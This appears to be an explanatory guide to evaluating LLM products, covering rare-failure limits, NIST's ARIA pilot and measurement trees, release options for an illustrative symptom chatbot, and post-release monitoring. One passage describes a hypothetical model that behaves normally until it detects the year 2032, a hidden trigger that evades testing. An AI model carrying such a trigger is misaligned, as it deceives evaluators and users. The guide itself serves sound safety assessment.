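Testing can't show that an application never does something. A test run with no failures only gives an upper bound on the failure rate. OpenAI added a similar caution to the GPT-6 Astra system card six days after publishing it, noting that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

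A test of 300,000 replies cannot directly confirm failure rates far below 1 in 100,000, and such rates matter for the largest products. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), people exchange billions of messages about health with ChatGPT every week. Even if the test found no failures, that result would be compatible with 10,000 failures in every billion replies. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore predicts that events nobody saw during development will become prominent after release. Weighted sampling and extrapolation can produce lower estimates of the failure rate, but these rest on assumptions that only a much larger sample could check.

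An evaluation also can't support claims about kinds of failure that nobody has thought of, because a grader counts only what its instructions describe. An open-ended audit of replayed conversations helps find failures that occur at least a few times in 100,000 replies, but not rarer ones.

Finally, no test can establish a failure rate for conditions it did not include. Users may start asking the chatbot about a new disease, or people may find a way of asking that gets round its safeguards. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) of the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, gives the extreme example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. An assessor sampling conversations today would estimate a failure rate of zero, however many they sampled. Hilton thinks examining a model's internal workings is more promising than sampling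 its replies, but the experiments in the talk used models with one to four layers, far smaller than those in any current product.

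## Reaching a release decision and checking it afterwards

Somebody has to decide whether to release an application even though no test can rule out every harm. The assessor has results from graded conversations, stress tests and perhaps a test with people, and these may disagree. NIST faced this problem in ARIA (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI), the research programme whose pilot included the public red-teaming exercise of 2024. ARIA put the same applications through three kinds of test and combined the results into one score.

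### The ARIA pilot

Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) report in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* that five organisations submitted seven applications across three scenarios. In TV Spoilers, the application had to discuss a series without giving away the plot. In Meal Planner, it had to respect the user's diet, and in Pathfinder, it had to plan trips without inventing places or routes. The scenarios were harmless stand-ins for more serious risks, with spoilers, for example, representing private or dangerous information.

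NIST counted two opposite failures as violations: giving out prohibited information and withholding permitted information. An application therefore couldn't do well by refusing everything.

The three tests of a meal planner worked like this:

- *Scripted prompts.* A tester entered eight fixed messages about burgers and hot dogs for the Fourth of July. They included versions for a vegetarian, for someone with a nut allergy and for someone with coeliac disease, and one asked for the meat "the more raw, the better".
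- *Red teaming.* People tried to get recipes with forbidden ingredients, or to make the application hold back recipes it should have given.
- *Field test.* People planned a meal of their own choice, chatted for as long as they liked and then filled in a questionnaire.

Seven annotators labelled 508 dialogues from the pilot, marking, for example, whether a reply broke the rules or contained out-of-date information. Red teamers and field testers also gave their opinions.

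### The measurement tree

NIST combines the labels and opinions in a measurement tree, which Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) describe in *Branching Out*. The leaves are the raw data, and each node above them summarises the nodes below it with a function the designers choose, such as the mean or the maximum.

The overall score depends on how data points are grouped and how their scores are combined. For example, if four data points score 1, 3, 2 and 2, pairing them as (1, 3) and (2, 2) and using means throughout gives an overall score of 2. Using maximums instead gives 3. Using means but grouping the points as (1) and (3, 2, 2) gives about 1.7.

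In the ARIA tree, every answer becomes a number from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk. The tree summarises the answers to each question, then combines the questions into one score for the annotators and one for the testers. The mean of those two is the score for that kind of test. Scripted prompts have only an annotators' score. At the top, the overall score is the maximum of the three tests. NIST published three examples, and the last column adds the average that it did not use:

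| Application | Scripted prompts | Red teaming | Field test | Overall (maximum) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 | 2.88 | 1.99 |
| TV application | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 | 4.29 | 3.38 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 | 6.30 | 4.16 |

NIST warns against comparing the applications with each other, because each one had a different task.

### What an average hides and what a maximum hides

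The meal planner's average score of 4.16 would have hidden how badly it did on the scripted prompts, where annotators' labels gave it 9.00 for basic functioning and 7.00 for the quality of its replies (higher scores are worse). Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible explanations: users may have missed faults that annotators noticed, the application may handle scripted messages poorly, or the script may not resemble real meal planning. The first would be a reason not to release the application, and the third would be a reason to rewrite the test.

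The maximum reveals the problem but leaves out the results of the other two tests. The meal planner would score 6.30 whether its field test result was 0 or 6, so a developer who fixed everything the field testers complained about would see no improvement in the score.

Taking the maximum also tends to overstate risk, because the highest score is often high partly by chance. If an application's true score were 3 on all three tests, and each measurement had a standard error of 1, the highest of the three would average about 3.8. Greenberg and colleagues caution that the meal planner's high scores came from small samples. Below the top level, the tree relies mostly on means, which can hide a rare but severe failure. If one recipe in 50 contained nuts that the user was allergic to, the score for the question about violations would rise by only 0.2.

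The TV application shows a different weakness, in that much of its supposed risk score came from poor typical behaviour. Its worst result came from the field test, where testers found it unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying (5.00 each) but reported no spoilers (0.0). Annotators did find violations in the field-test dialogues, which testers may have missed because people who haven't seen a series can't always recognise a spoiler.

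The field test was the worst result only because the tree takes the median of the testers' answers there. With the mean, the testers' score would have been 3.33 and the field test score about 3.46, so red teaming would have set the overall score, at 3.55.

Suppose the symptom chatbot's failure rates went into such a tree, with 10% counting as 1 point. Version A would score 0.4 for all conversations and 1.0 for emergencies, and version B would score 0.7 and 0.2. B has the lower maximum, so it would look safer. But if B gave poor answers in 11% of all conversations, its maximum would be 1.1 and A would look safer, because the scale doesn't account for the severity of failures.

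Greenberg and colleagues define a stricter comparison. One tree ranks below another of the same design only if none of its nodes scores higher than the matching node in the other tree. A does better on ordinary conversations and B does better on emergencies, so neither ranks below the other, and somebody has to decide how much each result matters.

### How far the annotators disagreed

In the first round, annotators recorded 964 answers on whether an application had violated its rules. They answered yes 185 times, no 445 times and "unable to determine" 111 times. In the other 223 cases, an earlier answer had made the question irrelevant. After calibration, in which annotators get feedback on how they apply the criteria, there were 49 yeses and 218 noes.

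The share of yeses among the clear answers fell from 29% to 18%. The calibrated set is less than half the size of the first set, so part of the fall may be due to which dialogues it included. These totals also don't show how often two annotators disagreed about the same dialogue, which a kappa would measure.

Annotators and field testers also disagreed, but neither group's scores were consistently worse. The annotators' score was worse for the meal planner (3.56 against the testers' 2.03), while the testers' score was worse for the TV application (5.00 against the annotators' 3.58).

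NIST chose which questions would feed into the score only after testing. In its pilot report, it said it planned to make that choice earlier, while writing the questions, to look into giving some questions more weight, and to carry uncertainty up through the tree. On September 18, 2026, NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which outlines the components of an ARIA-style evaluation. Anyone planning one should start from the manual and fix the shape of the tree before seeing any results.

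According to Schwartz, Waters and colleagues (2024) in *The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document*, NIST doesn't set thresholds for its evaluations. A question-and-answer piece from AFCEA, an association for military communications, adds that ARIA is not meant for oversight or certification. Whether 6.30 is too high for a meal planner is therefore up to whoever would release it.

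### Comparing versions A and B with the limits

Both versions of the symptom chatbot meet the limit for typical behaviour, which is at least 90% good answers.

On emergencies, A fails clearly. It tells 100 of 1,000 people to wait, and the limit is 5%. B tells 20 to wait and gives another eight no usable reply, so its failure rate is 2.8%, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9% to 4.0%. It passes. (All figures for the chatbot remain illustrative.)

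The same limit applies separately to people who write in a second language. The test included 150 cases from this group, and B failed six, or 4%. With so few cases, the interval runs from 1.8% to 8.5%, so the test can't show that B meets the limit. If the failure rate stayed at 4%, the assessor would need about 1,850 cases from this group to show that it does.

Without the chatbot, 12% of people with emergencies would wait, so 3,520 of 4,000 would get emergency care. With B, only 2,980 would get it if a quarter of users ignore correct advice, as in the earlier example. B could therefore meet every limit on its replies and still leave people worse off than having no chatbot.

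The figure of 3,520 is probably too high, because the nurse's 5% counts only wrong advice, and some callers ignore good advice. But the comparison shows that the developer needs to measure people's decisions on both sides.

### The options

The choice is wider than yes or no:

- *Release to everyone.* Neither version has earned this. A fails the limit, and nobody knows what B's users decide.
- *Restrict.* The developer could offer B only to people writing in their first language. The excluded users would then fall back on other sources, which may serve them worse than B does.
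- *Add a safeguard.* The developer could add a rule to version A that shows the emergency number whenever someone mentions certain symptoms. Suppose it corrects 300 of the 400 failures a month but sends 3,000 more people to urgent care needlessly. A would then tell 2.5% of people with emergencies to wait and answer 94.7% of all conversations well. It would come close to B on emergencies and beat it on everything else. The developer would have to test the whole application again, because the rule changes both answers.
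- *Run a limited trial.* The developer could offer B to 5% of users for a month, or 10,000 conversations. About 200 of those people would have emergencies, and B would wrongly tell about four of them to wait.
- *Refuse.* This suits an application that does worse than its comparator and has no obvious remedy.

A limited trial is the best choice for B if it has a control group, such as people who get a link to the health service's website instead. About 130 emergencies in each group would be enough to detect a gap as large as the one between 3,520 and 2,980. If only 39% of people answer follow-up calls, as in the Kenyan clinics, the trial would take about seven weeks.

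### Hard limits or weighing benefits against harms

A team can set a hard limit on severe harm and reject any version that exceeds it, whatever its benefits. Alternatively, it can add up each version's benefits and harms and choose the one with the best total.

One reason to set hard limits on severe harms is that a weighted total can let many small benefits outweigh them. A gives 6,000 more good answers a month than B, and B prevents 16 deaths or lasting injuries. If one such harm counts as much as 300 good answers, A scores higher, by 6,000 to 4,800. B scores higher only when the weight exceeds 375. Few people would accept that a few thousand clearer answers about colds could justify those deaths and injuries, and the people who get the clearer answers are mostly not the people who get hurt. Hard limits are also more reliable when a launch date is near, because a team under pressure to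 launch can choose a severity weight that favours release.

The argument for weighing is that refusing to release an application can also do harm. Suppose a third version tells 6% of people with emergencies to wait. A 5% limit would rule it out, although 12% would wait without the chatbot. If people follow the chatbot's advice, refusing to release it would leave 240 more people at home with an emergency each month. A 5% limit also accepts a rate of 4.9% and rejects one of 5.1%, although a test of 1,000 cases can't distinguish between them.

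The developer can combine the two approaches by setting a limit on severe harm for each group of users, no higher than the rate they would face otherwise, and weighing benefits only among versions that meet it. The third version would then pass for people who would have searched the web (15% of whom would wait) and fail for those who would have phoned the nurse (5% of whom would wait). The developer could offer it to the first group and give the second the nurse's number. In practice, the developer may not know which group a user belongs to, in which case the lower limit is safer.

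### Monitoring after release

Live use can differ from any test, so measurement has to continue after release. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a review written for NIST, draws on three workshops and 87 papers and divides monitoring into six kinds. The three most relevant to users check whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, and whether people find it clear and good. The others cover security, legal compliance and large-scale effects on society.

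The most useful approach is to repeat the measurements from before release on live conversations, with the same graders, which also checks any forecast the developer made. NIST recommends documenting performance before and after deployment. For version B, the monthly checks might be:

| Measure | Before release | Monthly check | Investigate if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good answers | 93% | 1,000 random conversations | fewer than 910 are good |
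| Wrong advice in emergencies | 2% | Doctors read 500 conversations that describe an emergency | 17 or more people are told to wait |
| Share of conversations that are emergencies | 2% | The same 1,000 random conversations | 35 or more are emergencies |
| What people did | Measured in the trial | Calls to users who agreed to follow-up | fewer seek emergency care than in the trial |

The trigger of 17 is a compromise, because a lower one would catch more real changes but also cause more false alarms. If B's failure rate stays at 2%, 500 emergencies will contain about ten failures, and the count will reach 17 by chance about one month in 40. If the rate doubles to 4%, the count will reach 17 in nearly four months out of five.

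Incident reports reveal kinds of failure that nobody thought to look for, but they can't be used to estimate rates. If B's wrong advice delayed care for 40 people a month and one in 20 of these cases were reported to the developer, the developer would receive two reports a month on average, and none in about one month in seven.

Patients may not know that a chatbot's medical advice was wrong, and their doctors may not know that it came from a chatbot. The developer should therefore make it easy to report problems from within the chat, ask local emergency departments to pass on cases, and have a doctor read the full conversation for each one.

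NIST plans to extend its guidance on responding to computer security incidents to cover AI malfunctions, according to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*. Participants in the workshop behind the plan wanted responsibilities to be clearly divided between vendors and their partners. For example, a symptom chatbot may use one company's model and another's leaflets, so somebody has to know who can switch it off at night.

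As well as any change to the model, the system prompt or the leaflets, these events should lead to a full retest, whatever the monthly figures show:

- a change to the filters or the grader
- a new group of users, such as a launch in another country
- a serious incident, or any harm that is not on the list of hazards

A company that rents its model may not hear when the supplier updates it. It can ask the supplier for a version that won't change, and it can run the same 50 cases every night and compare the replies with earlier ones. It should also keep the previous version ready so that it can switch back while it investigates a change in the replies.

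Rao and colleagues list open questions about monitoring, including how often to do it, how much of it to automate and how to avoid burdening users. They also report that organisations share too little information about incidents.

### Why results often change nothing

Good measurements are of little use if nobody acts on them. For *Results-Actionability Gap*, van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues (2026) interviewed 19 people who develop or evaluate LLM products in sectors such as health care, law and education. Seventeen had trouble turning evaluation results into improvements.

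One reason was that the results were vague. A tester told one team that its chatbot was patronising. The team believed her but couldn't tell whether to change the tone, the length of the replies or the personality in the system prompt.

Even a precise score may not show which components are at fault. One participant, whose team measured groundedness (whether the retrieved documents support an answer), asked colleagues, "If we get a groundedness score of 0.5, what do we do?" The best answer was that they would watch for trends, and nobody would say whether a bad score would lead them to withdraw the product. Another participant said that findings arrived so late that the team released the product anyway and postponed the repairs, which it never made.

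Van der Maden and colleagues conducted the interviews between February and May 2025. They recruited through professional networks, which probably reached people already interested in evaluation, and recorded what participants said they did. But the participants worked at organisations ranging from tiny firms to very large companies, and their complaints were similar in all of them.

van der Maden and colleagues recommend planning the evaluation together with the product, keeping a shared log of what the team learns, and changing one thing at a time. For each component, the team should write down in advance the likeliest failure, how it would notice and what it could adjust. An assessor can go one step further and attach an action and a named person to every threshold. For the symptom chatbot, the entry might read: "17 or more failures in 500 emergencies: the product manager restores the previous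 version the same day."

Changing one thing at a time makes causes easier to find, but it can miss combinations. Suppose a version tells 100 of 1,000 people with emergencies to wait:

| People told to wait, of 1,000 | Old leaflets | New leaflets |
|---|---|---|
| Old prompt | 100 | 110 |
| New prompt | 60 | 20 |

A team that tried the new leaflets first would find them slightly harmful and discard them. It would then adopt the new prompt and stop at 60. The new leaflets help only when the prompt tells the model to ask about warning signs that the leaflets describe. When a team suspects that two components affect each other, it should test all four combinations of the old and new versions.

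### A template for reporting both answers

The assessment report should give the results for typical behaviour and for risk to end users in separate tables and never combine them into one score. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a published procedure for planning evaluations, calls for success criteria that cover both the metrics and the uncertainty of the estimates, so each result needs an uncertainty interval beside its limit. The entries below are for version B, and the figures are illustrative.

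**Typical behaviour: what does the application usually do?**

| Entry | Version B |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 1,000 random conversations from one month; model grader, with physicians checking a sample |
| Good answers | 93.0% (interval 91.2% to 94.4%); limit 90% |
| Other outcomes | Needless urgent referral 5.0%, vague answer 2.0%, advice to wait in an emergency 0.04% |
| Weakest group | People writing in a second language: 88% good answers |
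| Alternative | Version A: 96.0% good answers |

**End-user risk: how likely is it to harm users, and how badly?**

| Entry | Version B |
|---|---|
| Evidence | 1,000 emergencies, 150 of them in a second language; 300 cases each for medicines and suicide risk |
| Wrong advice or no reply in an emergency | 2.8% (1.9% to 4.0%); limit 5% |
| The same, second language | 4.0% (1.8% to 8.5%); limit 5%, not shown to be met |
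| Needless urgent referral, people without an emergency | 5.1% (3.9% to 6.7%); limit 10% |
| Medicines and suicide risk | No failures in 300 cases each, so the rate could be up to 1% |
| Deaths and lasting injuries from wrong advice | About 4 a month; 0.4 to 12, depending on how often a delay does lasting damage |
| Alternative | Without the chatbot, about 12% of people with emergencies would wait; the share after using B is unknown |

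**Decision**

| Entry | Version B |
|---|---|
| Decision and reason | Trial with 5% of users and a control group, because nobody has measured what users decide |
| Who decided | The two emergency doctors, the product manager and the four patients who set the limits |
| Left out | Speech input |
| Measures considered and dropped | User satisfaction, because it doesn't show whether people chose the right care |
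| What would end the trial early | Any death or lasting injury linked to the advice, or significantly fewer people seeking emergency care than in the control group |
| Next review | After seven weeks, or at once if the model changes |
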